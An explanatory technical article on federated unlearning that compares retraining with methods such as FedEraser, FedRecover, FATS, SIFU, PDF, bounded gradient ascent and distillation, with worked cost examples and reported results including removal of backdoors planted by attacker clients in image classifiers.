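# Making federated unlearning efficient without retraining the global model from scratch

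## What federated unlearning is and why retraining is expensive

Federated unlearning is the removal of chosen data from a machine-learning model that many participants trained together without pooling their data. These participants, called clients, may be phones holding what their owners typed or hospitals holding patient scans. Each client trains on its own data and sends only changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them into one global model. If the operator later has to remove a client's data, deleting the files is not enough, because the parameters still reflect what the model learned from them. The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain from scratch without the data. Most research on federated unlearning is about avoiding this retraining.

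Privacy law is the best-known reason for removing data, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) adds data that is poisoned by an attacker, out of date or mistaken. That paper presents FedEraser, a method that rebuilds the model from stored updates. A client may also leave the collaboration and want its contribution removed. The reason affects which methods are usable, because a hospital that leaves on good terms might help remove its contribution, while an attacker will not.

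### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to train such a model is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced at Google. Training proceeds in rounds, and round $t$ goes like this:

1. The server picks a random set of clients, $S_t$, and sends each of them the current global model $w_t$.
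2. Each client $k$ in the set runs a few passes of gradient descent on its own data, which turns $w_t$ into a local model $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends back its local model or, equivalently, its update, the difference $\Delta_k(w_t) = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
4. The server averages the results, weighting each client by its number of training records $n_k$.

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\, \Delta_k(w_t), \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}$$

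A client with 2,000 records therefore counts twice as much as one with 1,000. The notation $\Delta_k(w_t)$ shows that an update depends on both the client's data and the global model that the client received.

### What counts as having forgotten

The reference for every unlearning method is the retrained model, the one that the same training procedure yields when the departing client never takes part. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, write the goal as two inequalities. Let $F_{\text{ret}}$ be a model's average loss on the retained data and $F_{\text{tar}}$ its average loss on the forget data. An unlearned model $w_u$ should then satisfy, relative to the retrained model $w_r$,

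$$F_{\text{ret}}(w_u) - F_{\text{ret}}(w_r) \le \delta, \qquad |F_{\text{tar}}(w_u) - F_{\text{tar}}(w_r)| \le \varepsilon$$

for small tolerances $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. The condition on the retained data is one-sided, since nobody minds a model that does better there than the retrained one. The condition on the forget data cuts both ways. A model that does conspicuously badly on the departing client's records does not behave like a model that never saw them, and the oddity may itself reveal that someone asked for a removal.

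Similar average losses are a fairly weak requirement, because two models can have similar losses and still differ in what an attacker could extract. Exact unlearning is stricter. Two retraining runs will not give identical parameters, because the starting parameters, the choice of clients and the order of the data all vary randomly, so exact unlearning requires the same probability distribution over models that retraining would give. Approximate unlearning only comes close to that distribution. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024) use this division in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a review of the field, and note that exact methods other than plain retraining usually need extra computation and storage to achieve their precision.

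Researchers often check forgetting with a membership inference attack, a test used to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. These attacks work because models tend to be more confident on records they trained on. A common score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. Guessing gives 50%, but the retrained model may score differently. Nguyen and Pham measured 55.64% for a retrained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on the image dataset CIFAR-10 under strongly non-IID data (data whose distribution differs from client to client). They therefore judge each method by its gap to that figure.

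### Why removing a client's updates does not remove its influence

Subtracting the departing client's updates from the global model is not a reliable substitute for retraining, as a toy model with a single parameter shows. Clients A and B hold equal amounts of data. The best value of the parameter is 0 for A's data and 10 for B's, and local training moves the parameter halfway from the global value to the client's best value. The global value starts at 0.

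In round 1, A's update is 0 and B's is +5, so the average moves the global model to 2.5. In round 2, A's update is −1.25 and B's is +3.75, which moves the model to 3.75. B then leaves. Removing B's last update, at its weight of one half, gives 1.875. Removing both of B's updates gives −0.625. Training with A alone would have kept the model at 0.

The leftover −0.625 comes from A's round 2 update, which corrected for a shift that B caused in round 1. Removing B's contribution removes the shift but leaves A's correction for it. Every update after the first round depends on earlier updates in this way, whatever the model's size. Liu and colleagues call this a forward coupling of information between rounds. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* that deleting a client's past updates from the stored history is insufficient, because later model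 states depend on them.

The server also usually has few earlier models to go back to that the departing client hasn't influenced. If every client takes part in every round, the initial model is the only one. If the server samples 16 of 64 clients per round, as Nguyen and Pham do, the chance that a given client has not taken part after ten rounds is $0.75^{10}$, or under 6%.

When a client took part may matter as well as how often. Nguyen and Pham argue that influence is path-dependent, with updates in certain critical periods having a disproportionate effect. They used training histories to choose which retained clients should help with unlearning. Giving extra weight to the critical rounds raised accuracy on retained data from 49.60% to 54.48% on non-IID CIFAR-10, and by 0.62 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, an easier dataset of clothing images. This is only indirect evidence that timing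 matters, because it does not measure how much influence any one round left behind.

### Obstacles that centralised training does not have

A federated server receives model parameters but never raw data, so unlike a company that trained a model in its own data centre, it cannot inspect the records it wants to forget. This rules out unlearning methods that split the training set in advance or calculate the effect of individual records. If the departing client has already left, nobody remaining in the system can examine the data to be forgotten.

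When clients hold non-IID data, removing some of them affects the model much more than removing others. If several hospitals hold similar scans, the model should keep nearly all of its ability after one leaves. But when a single hospital supplied every case of a rare disease, properly forgetting that hospital's data means losing the ability to recognize the disease. The server has no advance information about which case applies.

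Random client selection also makes it hard to isolate one participant's contribution, because the final model depends on which clients the server drew and in what order. For the same reason, a comparison with a single retrained model partly reflects chance.

Retraining also depends on the original clients returning to repeat their training, but devices are often unavailable and some users will have uninstalled the app. A phone typically joins training only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, conditions that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists for mobile devices. In a trace of 1,000 devices used in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026), 213 were available less than 5% of the time, and over 60% were available less than half the time. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client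 Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports average availability between 15% and roughly 50% across several production systems.

### Four kinds of cost

"Expensive" can refer to the computation that clients perform, the data sent between clients and server, the storage the server needs, or the time everyone waits. It helps to keep these separate because a method that reduces one often increases another.

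Consider a collaboration of 20 clients that trained for 100 rounds, all taking part each time. The model has 10 million parameters of 4 bytes each, so one copy is 40 MB. One client leaves. In each retraining round the 19 remaining clients download the global model and upload a result of the same size:

$$19 \times 100 \times 2 \times 40\ \text{MB} = 152{,}000\ \text{MB} = 152\ \text{GB}$$

The original run moved 160 GB, and retraining without one of the twenty clients reduces that by only 5%. Computation falls by a similar proportion, because the remaining clients repeat all of their local training, 1,900 client-rounds in total, although their own data has not changed.

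If five clients leave one after another and the operator retrains each time, the total is 680 GB. Retraining once, after all five have asked, would take only 120 GB, but the first client's data would stay in the model until then, which is hard to reconcile with a legal right to erasure.

The numbers above are for an invented case, but the model size is realistic. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026) lists retraining of an 11.3-million-parameter model at 42.73 MB of communication per round and $5.81 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. The 42.73 MB is about the size of the model, so it appears to count a single transfer for a single client. For a whole system with 64 clients and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Pham put retraining at 845 GB, including the original training. The methods that communicate the least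 in their comparison total about 215 GB, also including the original training, so retraining alone must account for roughly 630 GB or more.

Whether communication or computation limits retraining more depends on the clients. McMahan and colleagues treated communication as the main constraint for phones, with uploads of 1 MB per second or less, and computation as negligible by comparison. At 1 MB per second, each client in the example needs 40 seconds to upload one result and over an hour to upload all 100. For hospitals with good connections and large models, computation may well be the greater constraint.

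Waiting time is easy to underestimate because it can't be worked out from the other figures. McMahan and colleagues expected a phone to join only a small number of rounds per day. At four rounds a day, 100 rounds take 25 days, however fast each upload is. A server that waits for every client it selected must also wait for the slowest, and one dropout can stall the round. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes how Google's production system handled this by inviting 130% of the devices it needed, since between 6% and 10% dropped out on average. Inviting extra devices reduces the wait but adds computation and traffic.

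Storage is the only resource that retraining uses sparingly. The server can discard each update after averaging it, and McMahan and colleagues thought it should, for privacy. Many of the more efficient unlearning methods depend on keeping those updates. *FedQUIT* (2024), which proposes a method that runs on the departing client's device, argues that storing a history linked to individual clients weakens the privacy design of federated learning and may become impractical with very many clients. Efficiency comparisons do not always include this storage. In *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026), FedRecovery, which corrects the model from stored updates, needs much less communication and computation than the other methods compared, but the comparison leaves out the storage its history requires.

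### How the 2024 review treats efficiency

Jeong and colleagues (2024) present the demands of retraining as a large part of why the field exists. They describe retraining as the trivial solution but reject it because it takes a lot of time, memory and other resources, and is sometimes infeasible. They say researchers typically evaluate unlearning methods on efficiency, efficacy (how well the model has forgotten the target data) and fidelity (how much accuracy it keeps on the rest).

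The review counts 52 papers on federated unlearning up to 13 May 2024. Its table of metrics lists 21 that report unlearning time, mostly in seconds and sometimes in rounds, while five report memory and two report a speed-up ratio. The table has no separate entry for data transferred, which is odd because communication is often the bottleneck in federated learning. One measure is the percentage of rounds saved, $(T - T_u)/T \times 100$, where $T$ is the number of rounds for retraining and $T_u$ the number for unlearning. A method that needs 20 rounds instead of 100 scores 80%, even if each round takes twice the usual local work.

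In the review's closing list of research gaps, efficiency comes up mainly under scalability and fairness, where Jeong and colleagues warn that communication or computation bottlenecks would become a serious problem in systems that may have up to millions of clients. The list also includes unrealistic non-IID data, the risk of leaks and the lack of a common benchmark, but it has no separate item for efficiency.

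The review describes more specific memory and computing problems in its takeaways on each family of methods. For methods that reuse past updates, it says that with larger models or longer training "saving all model updates is infeasible due to its high memory requirement", and it calls for better ways to choose which updates to keep. Another family estimates the effect of a removal from the inverse Hessian, a matrix built from the second derivatives of the loss. Calculating that matrix directly takes too much computation, and the review suggests that approximations could be made both faster and more accurate. A third approach groups clients into clusters so that only one cluster has to retrain when a client leaves. This saves time, but a good clustering is hard to find, and the scheme can quickly become infeasible when requests are frequent and come from random clients.

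## Rebuilding the model from stored updates or partial retraining

FedEraser, which Liu and colleagues presented as the first efficient unlearning method for federated learning, uses extra storage to make unlearning faster. The server saves clients' updates during training and uses them after a removal request, so the remaining clients repeat only part of their work. Later methods save other information or have fewer clients retrain, but they also depend on preparations made before any client asks to leave.

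### How FedEraser works

During training, the server saves every client's update once every $\Delta t$ rounds. With $\Delta t = 2$, for example, it saves rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on. When a client leaves, the server goes back to the initial model and adds the average of the remaining clients' stored updates from round 1. These updates need no correction, because the clients computed them before the departing client had any effect on the model. For each later saved round, the procedure is as follows:

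1. The server sends the partly rebuilt model to the remaining clients.
2. Each remaining client $k$ trains it briefly, for a share $r$ of the normal local training, and returns a new update $v_k$.
3. The server keeps the direction of $v_k$ but gives it the length of $u_k$, the update that the client sent in that round of the original training.
4. The server averages these calibrated updates, weighting each client by its number of records, and adds the result to the partly rebuilt model.

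The calibration in step 3 is

$$\tilde{u}_k = \|u_k\|\,\frac{v_k}{\|v_k\|}$$

If a model had two parameters, the stored update were (3, 4) and the brief training gave (1, 0), the calibrated update would be (5, 0). (The printed formula for step 4 divides the average by the number of remaining clients once more. The accompanying text describes an ordinary weighted average, so this is probably a misprint.)

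The new direction comes from a model that the departing client did not train, but the length still comes from the original run. In the toy model with clients A and B, A's stored update from round 2 had a length of 1.25 only because B had pulled the model away from A's best value. Calibration would stretch any small new update from A to that length. FedEraser is therefore approximate, and it has no formal guarantee.

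The expected speed-up follows from the two settings. Suppose the original training took $R$ rounds and normal local training takes time $\tau$ per round. FedEraser needs $R/\Delta t$ rounds of length $r\tau$, so the ratio of the two times is

$$\frac{R\,\tau}{(R/\Delta t)\,r\,\tau} = \frac{\Delta t}{r}$$

With $\Delta t = 2$ and $r = 0.5$ this gives a factor of 4. The calculation only counts local training, however. In the example with 20 clients and 100 rounds, the remaining clients would do a quarter of the local training that retraining requires, the equivalent of 475 client-rounds instead of 1,900. But they would still exchange full-size models in 50 rounds:

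$$19 \times 50 \times 2 \times 40\ \text{MB} = 76{,}000\ \text{MB} = 76\ \text{GB}$$

That is half of the 152 GB for retraining. The server must also have stored 20 updates of 40 MB from each of the 50 saved rounds, a total of 40 GB. If phones complete four rounds a day, the wait falls from 25 days to 12.5. Shorter local training does little to reduce it further.

### The original tests of FedEraser

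Liu and colleagues (2021) tested these settings with 20 clients on four datasets: census records (Adult), shopping histories (Purchase), handwritten digits (MNIST) and the CIFAR-10 images. FedEraser was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast as retraining. On CIFAR-10 it took 751 seconds instead of 3,010. Its test accuracy differed from that of the retrained model by 0.61% on average. The networks were very small, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The tests ran on one workstation, so the times include no network transfers, and on slow connections the speed-up would probably be closer to twofold.

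The tests also show that calibration is necessary. Adding up the remaining clients' stored updates without calibrating them took a fraction of a second, but the resulting model had an accuracy of only 0.408 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.562 for FedEraser.

To test whether the model had forgotten the departing client's records, Liu and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on them. They report the attack's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive guesses that were correct with the share of training records it found. A perfect attack scores 1. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.951 for the original model and 0.629 after unlearning, about 2% below the retrained model's score. On Adult, it fell from 0.714 to 0.563, compared with 0.571 for retraining.

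With $\Delta t = 10$ they report a speed-up of 12 times, but their times for Adult, 19.1 seconds against 169 for retraining, give a factor of about 9, and the formula predicts 20. They also suspected that this model had not fully forgotten the departing client's data. When they raised $\Delta t$ from 1 to 10, accuracy on that client's census records rose from 83.8% to 84.4%, while test accuracy fell by 0.21%. A rise only on the data meant to be forgotten could mean that some of its influence remained.

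This evidence is fairly weak. The differences on Adult are small, and on the other two datasets in that experiment test accuracy rose as well, so the gains on the client's records may reflect general improvement rather than retained information about that client. On Purchase, for example, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 93.7% on the client's records and from 80.1% to 92.1% on the test data.

A later test casts doubt on how much time FedEraser saves. In *SIFU*, Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022) removed three batches of ten clients from a collaboration of 100, then continued training until the model reached a fixed accuracy on the remaining clients' data. FedEraser forgot the removed clients' data satisfactorily but needed more rounds than retraining did. The researchers were testing a competing method of their own, but the result suggests that a quickly rebuilt model may need many recovery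 rounds.

### Estimating updates on the server

FedEraser still needs every remaining client in every rebuilt round. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces client participation by having the server estimate most updates itself. Cao, Jia and colleagues designed the method to remove attackers, but point out that an operator could also use it to remove an honest client who leaves.

The server stores the global model $w_t$ and every client's update $g_k^t$ from every round. After a request it restarts from the initial model and goes through the rounds again without the departing client. In round $t$ the rebuilt model $\hat{w}_t$ differs from $w_t$, so the server corrects each stored update for the difference:

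$$\hat{g}_k^t = g_k^t + H_k^t\,(\hat{w}_t - w_t)$$

Here $H_k^t$ describes how the client's update changes as the model changes. In the toy model, A always moves the parameter halfway towards 0, so its update changes by −0.5 for each unit the parameter moves. A's stored update in round 2 was −1.25, when the global value was 2.5. Without B, the model would have stayed at 0, and the estimate is $-1.25 + (-0.5)(0 - 2.5) = 0$, which is exactly the update A would have sent.

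The Hessian $H_k^t$ is far too large to calculate for a neural network, so the server approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that compares recent changes in the model with the changes in the client's updates. This requires some exact updates, and the estimates become less accurate as those updates get older. By default, clients therefore compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. The server also requests an exact update whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value.

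In a training run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires 222 exact rounds, so FedRecover can save at most 89% of the clients' work. Cao and colleagues measured a saving of 88% on MNIST after 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a label the attacker chose. FedRecover and retraining both reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 1%, and both produced a model with a test error of 7%.

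Shorter runs save less. With the same schedule, the 100-round example would need 32 exact rounds and 49 GB of communication, a saving of 68%. Strongly non-IID data reduces the saving further, because more estimates look abnormal. The saving also depends on how the operator retrains. Clients in these tests processed one small batch of data per round, so training took many rounds. When Cao and colleagues let retraining use 50 batches per round, it needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much computation.

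FedRecover's proof that the rebuilt model stays close to the retrained one requires a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single minimum. Neural networks do not have such a loss, so the evidence that FedRecover works for them is experimental.

### Retraining only if the departing client took part

*Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) achieves exact unlearning with a method called FATS. In each round the server draws a small number of clients at random and records which ones it drew, and each of them trains on small random batches. When a client leaves, the server restarts training from the first round in which that client took part. If it never drew the client, it keeps the model.

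If the departing client was never sampled, the model can validly be kept, because the draws were random draws from the remaining clients, which is what retraining would have used. The rounds before the client's first appearance can be kept for the same reason. FATS can also remove single records by checking whether a record ever appeared in a batch.

How often a restart is necessary depends on the sampling. If the server draws $K$ of $M$ clients in each of $R$ rounds, the probability of a restart after one request is at most

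$$\rho_C = \frac{K R}{M}$$

which is also the average number of times that the server draws a given client. With 10 of 10,000 phones in each of 100 rounds, $\rho_C$ is 0.1. In the example with 20 clients who all take part every time, it is 100, and FATS always has to retrain from the start.

FATS thus avoids retraining only when the removed client contributed nothing to the model. For a client who took part once, at a random time, the restart repeats about half of the rounds on average. That is still useful for an operator with many phones and few rounds, but FATS is of little use to a group of hospitals.

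Sampling less data also lowers accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose quickly with $\rho_C$ up to about 0.5 and then levelled off, while unlearning time kept increasing. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided among 3,550 clients, unlearning took on average less than half as long as retraining, even at the largest sample they tried.

The server has to store each round's client list and global model, while the clients keep their own batches and local models. Tao and colleagues also describe a lighter version in which one bit per client or record shows whether it ever took part in training. If the client or record to be deleted did, the server retrains from the beginning.

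### Returning to an earlier model and adding noise

Fraboni and colleagues' method, SIFU, can use an earlier model on which the departing client still has a small influence, and hides that influence with random noise.

During training, the server measures how far each client shifted the average in each round, and adds up these distances. In the authors' tests, the client's score $\Psi$ is simply this sum. After a request, the server returns to the last global model at which the score was below a chosen limit. It adds Gaussian noise to every parameter and continues training with the remaining clients. The standard deviation of the noise is

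$$\sigma = \frac{\Psi}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

$\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the strength of the guarantee. The probability of any set of possible models may differ from what it would be without the client by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise on each parameter is about 4.8 times $\Psi$, although $\Psi$ measures a shift of the whole model. This is why the server usually can't add noise to the final model and stop there. Fraboni and colleagues tried that, and the model could not recover on CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100. If the operator permits very little noise, SIFU goes back to the initial model, which is the same as retraining.

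SIFU stores the scores and one earlier global model per client. In tests that limited unlearning to between 25% and 50% of the original training time, it did best on four of five image datasets. The formal guarantee does not strictly cover its neural-network results. For neural networks, the proof multiplies earlier shifts by a factor greater than 1 because those shifts can grow in later rounds, but Fraboni and colleagues set this factor to 1 in their tests, based on experiments.

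### Retraining with fewer clients

Retraining with only some of the remaining clients also makes unlearning more efficient. KNOT, one of the clustering methods that Jeong and colleagues review, groups similar clients and retrains one cluster. The operator has to form the clusters before training and prevent updates from passing between them; otherwise, one client would influence every cluster.

If the 20 clients in the example formed four clusters of five, one departure would require four clients to retrain and exchange 32 GB instead of 152 GB. But if one client left each cluster, all 16 remaining clients would have to retrain and exchange 128 GB. This is why the review warns about frequent requests from random clients.

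PDF, the method that Nguyen and Pham propose, makes its choice only after a request. During training the server keeps a short summary for each client: the average direction of its updates to the model's last layer, and two numbers that track how well these updates agreed with those of the whole group. When a client leaves, the server scores each remaining client:

$$\text{score} = \beta\,s + (1-\beta)(1-c)$$

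Here $s$ is the client's agreement with the group and $c$ is its similarity to the departing client, both between 0 and 1. A higher $\beta$ favours accuracy over forgetting. In the main tests, the 25 highest-scoring clients out of 63 took part in 20 unlearning rounds.

Nguyen and Pham report that PDF uses about 69% less communication and 57–61% less computation than retraining. On CIFAR-10, the communication totals are 259 GB for PDF and 845 GB for retraining. PDF's total includes about 215 GB for the original training, so unlearning itself took only about 45 GB. The retraining total is for all 63 clients taking part in each of 150 rounds, although the original training used only 16 per round. Retraining with 16 clients per round would have needed about 215 GB, and PDF's unlearning stage uses 79% less than that.

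The ranking matters, since choosing clients in the reverse order lowered accuracy on the retained data from 54.48% to 41.09% on non-IID CIFAR-10. However, the published comparison includes no randomly chosen group, so the gain over a random 25 clients is unknown. The departing client's data in these tests was also deliberately mislabeled, and further training with honest clients may overwrite the effect of such data more easily than that of ordinary data.

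### The privacy cost of keeping updates

The methods differ greatly in what the server must store. The table compares them using the example with 20 clients, 100 rounds and a 40 MB model.

| Method | Stored on the server before any request | Size |
|---|---|---|
| FedEraser | Every client's update from every second round | 40 GB |
| FedRecover | Every client's update and the global model from every round | 84 GB |
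| FATS | Each round's global model and list of clients | 4 GB |
| SIFU | One earlier global model per client, plus scores | At most 0.8 GB |
| PDF | One last-layer direction and two numbers per client | About 0.2 MB for a last layer of 2,570 parameters |

Update histories grow with the number of clients and rounds. Cao and colleagues needed up to 200 GB of storage in their tests, and estimate that a million clients who each join 100 rounds would need about 100 TB, even with a small network.

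Storing updates can also create a privacy risk, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from an individual update. Cao and colleagues argue that the stored history adds no risk if the attacker controls the server during training, since all the updates pass through it anyway, but they acknowledge that the history may add risk if the attacker breaks in afterwards. FedEraser doesn't use the departing client's own updates, so the server can delete those when the request arrives. Until then it must keep every client's updates, because it can't know who will leave.

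Keeping individual updates also conflicts with secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. Clients agree on random masks that cancel out in the sum. In round 1 of the toy model, A could add 7 to its update of 0 and B could subtract 7 from its update of 5. The server would receive 7 and −2, which still add up to 5 but reveal neither update. An operator who uses this protocol has no individual updates to store, so FedEraser and FedRecover cannot work as designed. PDF has the same problem on a smaller scale because it needs each client's changes to the last layer.

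Fraboni and colleagues offer a way round this for SIFU. Each client can calculate its own shift from the new global model $w_{t+1}$ and its local model $w_{t+1}^k$:

$$\frac{n_k}{n - n_k}\,\|w_{t+1} - w_{t+1}^k\|$$

where $n_k$ is its number of records and $n$ the total. It then needs to report only this one number. The drawback is that the server must trust the report, and an attacker could understate its influence. A similar change might work for FedEraser, whose formula uses stored updates only for their length after the first round. FATS needs no individual updates on the server at all, so it should be compatible with masking.

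Other proposals protect the updates with additional techniques. Jeong and colleagues list homomorphic encryption (which allows calculations on encrypted data), differential privacy (which adds noise), and a trusted third party between the clients and the server. They note that most papers add such techniques without a theoretical analysis of security. Encryption also increases computation, noise can reduce accuracy, and a third party is one more organisation the clients have to trust.

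## Changing the finished model by gradient ascent, distillation or direct edits

A finished model is already accurate on the remaining clients' data. An operator can change it to remove the departing client's influence, then restore lost accuracy with a few recovery rounds, instead of rebuilding the model from an earlier state. The number of rounds needed depends on how well the change separates that client's contribution from everyone else's.

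### Gradient ascent within a fixed distance

Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. In gradient ascent, the departing client takes the same kind of step with the opposite sign and so raises the loss on its own data:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\nabla F_i(w)$$

Here $F_i$ is the client's average loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no upper limit. For a single record it equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.7 when $p$ is one half, 6.9 when it is one in a thousand and 13.8 when it is one in a million. Ascent can therefore continue indefinitely, and it changes parameters that the remaining clients also need.

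The toy model with clients A and B has the same problem. B's training moved the parameter halfway towards 10, so an ascent step of the same size moves it away from 10 by half the current distance. From 3.75, three steps lead to 0.625, −4.06 and −11.09. The first step happens to land near 0, the retrained value, but B cannot determine from its loss that it should stop there. In a CIFAR-10 test, *pFedUL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2026) found that unrestricted ascent left the remaining clients with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 84.3% after retraining.

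Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, limit how far ascent can go. They choose a reference model, the average of the other clients' latest local models, and keep the parameters within a fixed distance of it. The departing client can calculate this reference without seeing anyone else's model. If $N$ clients have equal weight, $w$ is the global model and $w_i$ is the departing client's last local model, the reference is

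$$w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{N w - w_i}{N-1}$$

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train a one-parameter model. Its global value is 1.0 and the departing client's value is 2.0. The five local values add up to 5, so the other four add up to 3 and average 0.75. If the clients have unequal amounts of data, the formula needs the departing client's actual weight. A client with 40% of the records would have to calculate $(1.0 - 0.4 \times 2.0)/0.6$, which is about 0.33.

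The formula also assumes that the client took part in the last round. That is normal for hospitals or banks, the setting Halimi and colleagues had in mind, but not for phones that the server selects at random.

The client starts from the reference and runs ascent for five passes over its data. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the client moves the model back to the nearest point inside it. If the permitted distance were 0.3 in the example, the parameter would have to stay between 0.45 and 1.05, and a step to 0.2 would end at 0.45. Halimi and colleagues set the limit to one third of the average distance between the reference and a randomly initialised model. (Their printed stopping rule ends ascent when the model comes close to the client's last local model. Ascent moves away from that model, so the inequality is probably the wrong way round.)

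The reference model still reflects some of the departing client's influence, because the other clients began their last round from a global model that client had helped train. Removing this influence therefore depends on the gradient ascent and the recovery rounds that follow, in which the remaining clients train as usual.

Halimi and colleagues tested the method with a small network and a departing client that had planted a backdoor. With five clients on MNIST, one recovery round gave 95.3% accuracy on clean images and reduced the backdoor's success rate to 11.38%. Retraining needed more than five rounds to do as well. They report that the method reduced communication by a factor of 5 to 24, but the reduction was smaller in the two MNIST comparisons for which they give exact amounts. To reach 98.13% accuracy, retraining needed 453 MB of uploads, 2.7 times the 167 MB needed by the method.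 Given the size of the network, these amounts correspond to about 17 rounds of retraining and 6 recovery rounds. When the departing client held mirrored images instead of a backdoor, retraining needed 1.8 times as much uploading as the method.

The backdoor here is just a convenient way to measure forgetting, because the method works only if the departing client cooperates and still has its data.

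Another option is to restrict the direction of ascent. *A Survey on Methods, Design Guidelines, and Evaluation Metrics* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the server keeps only the part of the ascent step that is orthogonal to a subspace derived from the other clients' data. If the model had two parameters and the subspace were the axis of the first, a step of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The method works less well when the departing client's data resembles the other clients' data, because little of the step then remains.

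### Subtracting updates and repairing the model by distillation

An operator who wants to remove an attacker needs a method that works without the attacker's help. Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, do all the work on the server. They first subtract the attacker's past updates from the global model, weighted as they were in the average. In the toy model this gave −0.625 instead of 0. Wu and colleagues correct this error afterwards.

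They make the correction with distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The old global model is the teacher and the damaged model is the student. The server runs unlabelled data through both and adjusts the student to reduce

$$L = T^2 \sum_x \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\sigma\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{old}}(x)}{T}\right)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{new}}(x)}{T}\right)\right)$$

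Here $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' raw scores for each class, $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Raising the temperature $T$ gives more probability to the teacher's less likely answers. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at $T = 1$, but 67%, 24% and 9% at $T = 2$. The student thus also learns which wrong answers the teacher assigns more probability to.

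Distillation can produce a student without the backdoor even though the teacher has it. The backdoor changes the teacher's outputs only when the trigger is present. If the server's images don't contain the trigger, the teacher's outputs match those of a normal model, and the student has no opportunity to learn the backdoor.

The subtraction is still necessary because training on clean images does not penalize a backdoor the model already contains. When Wu and colleagues let the honest clients continue training the original model, the attack still succeeded 94.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, an image-recognition network.

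The table shows what happened to the same network at each stage.

| Model | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| After subtraction | 32.9% | 0.0% |
| After distillation | 84.8% | 2.2% |
| Retrained | 84.3% | 3.8% |
| Distillation into a new random model | 78.6% | 1.7% |

Subtraction badly damages the model but leaves something useful behind, since distilling into a new model instead gave an accuracy about six percentage points lower. Honest clients computed their later updates from a model that already contained the backdoor, which Wu and colleagues overlook when they say that subtraction guarantees its removal. The low attack success after distillation is better evidence that the backdoor was removed.

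This reasoning does not carry over to ordinary personal data. If one hospital supplied every case of a rare disease, the old model would recognise that disease in the server's scans, and the student would learn to recognise it from the old model's outputs. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and attack success but did not test whether an attacker could still identify the departing client's records.

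The server has to store one running total of updates per client, which takes 0.8 GB in the example with 20 clients instead of FedEraser's 40 GB. It still has to see individual updates, so secure aggregation is not possible, and it needs suitable data of its own. In the image tests, this data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is a favourable case. When Wu and colleagues added images with the trigger to the server's MNIST data, the repaired model stayed clean as long as those images made up less than 10% of the data.

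In *FedQUIT*, the departing client derives a modified teacher from the current global model and trains on its own data for one round. This requires no stored updates or server data, but it again depends on the client's cooperation.

### Running ascent on small synthetic datasets

Distillation can also compress data. In *QuickDrop* (Dhasade, Ding and colleagues, 2023), each client condenses its training data into a synthetic set about 1% as large and later runs gradient ascent on that set.

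Clients build these sets during normal training. Each client starts with a few real images per class and repeatedly adjusts their pixels so that the gradient they produce resembles the gradient from the real data:

$$\min_{S_i} \sum_{t} d\big(\nabla L^{S_i}(w_t),\, \nabla L^{D_i}(w_t)\big)$$

$D_i$ is the client's real data, $S_i$ is its synthetic data, $w_t$ is the model at step $t$, and $d$ measures the distance between gradients. If the gradients match well, ascent on a few synthetic images has nearly the same effect as ascent on the whole dataset. After an unlearning request, one round of ascent and two recovery rounds are enough. The clients mix in an equal number of real images because synthetic images alone restore accuracy less well. The synthetic data never leaves the device.

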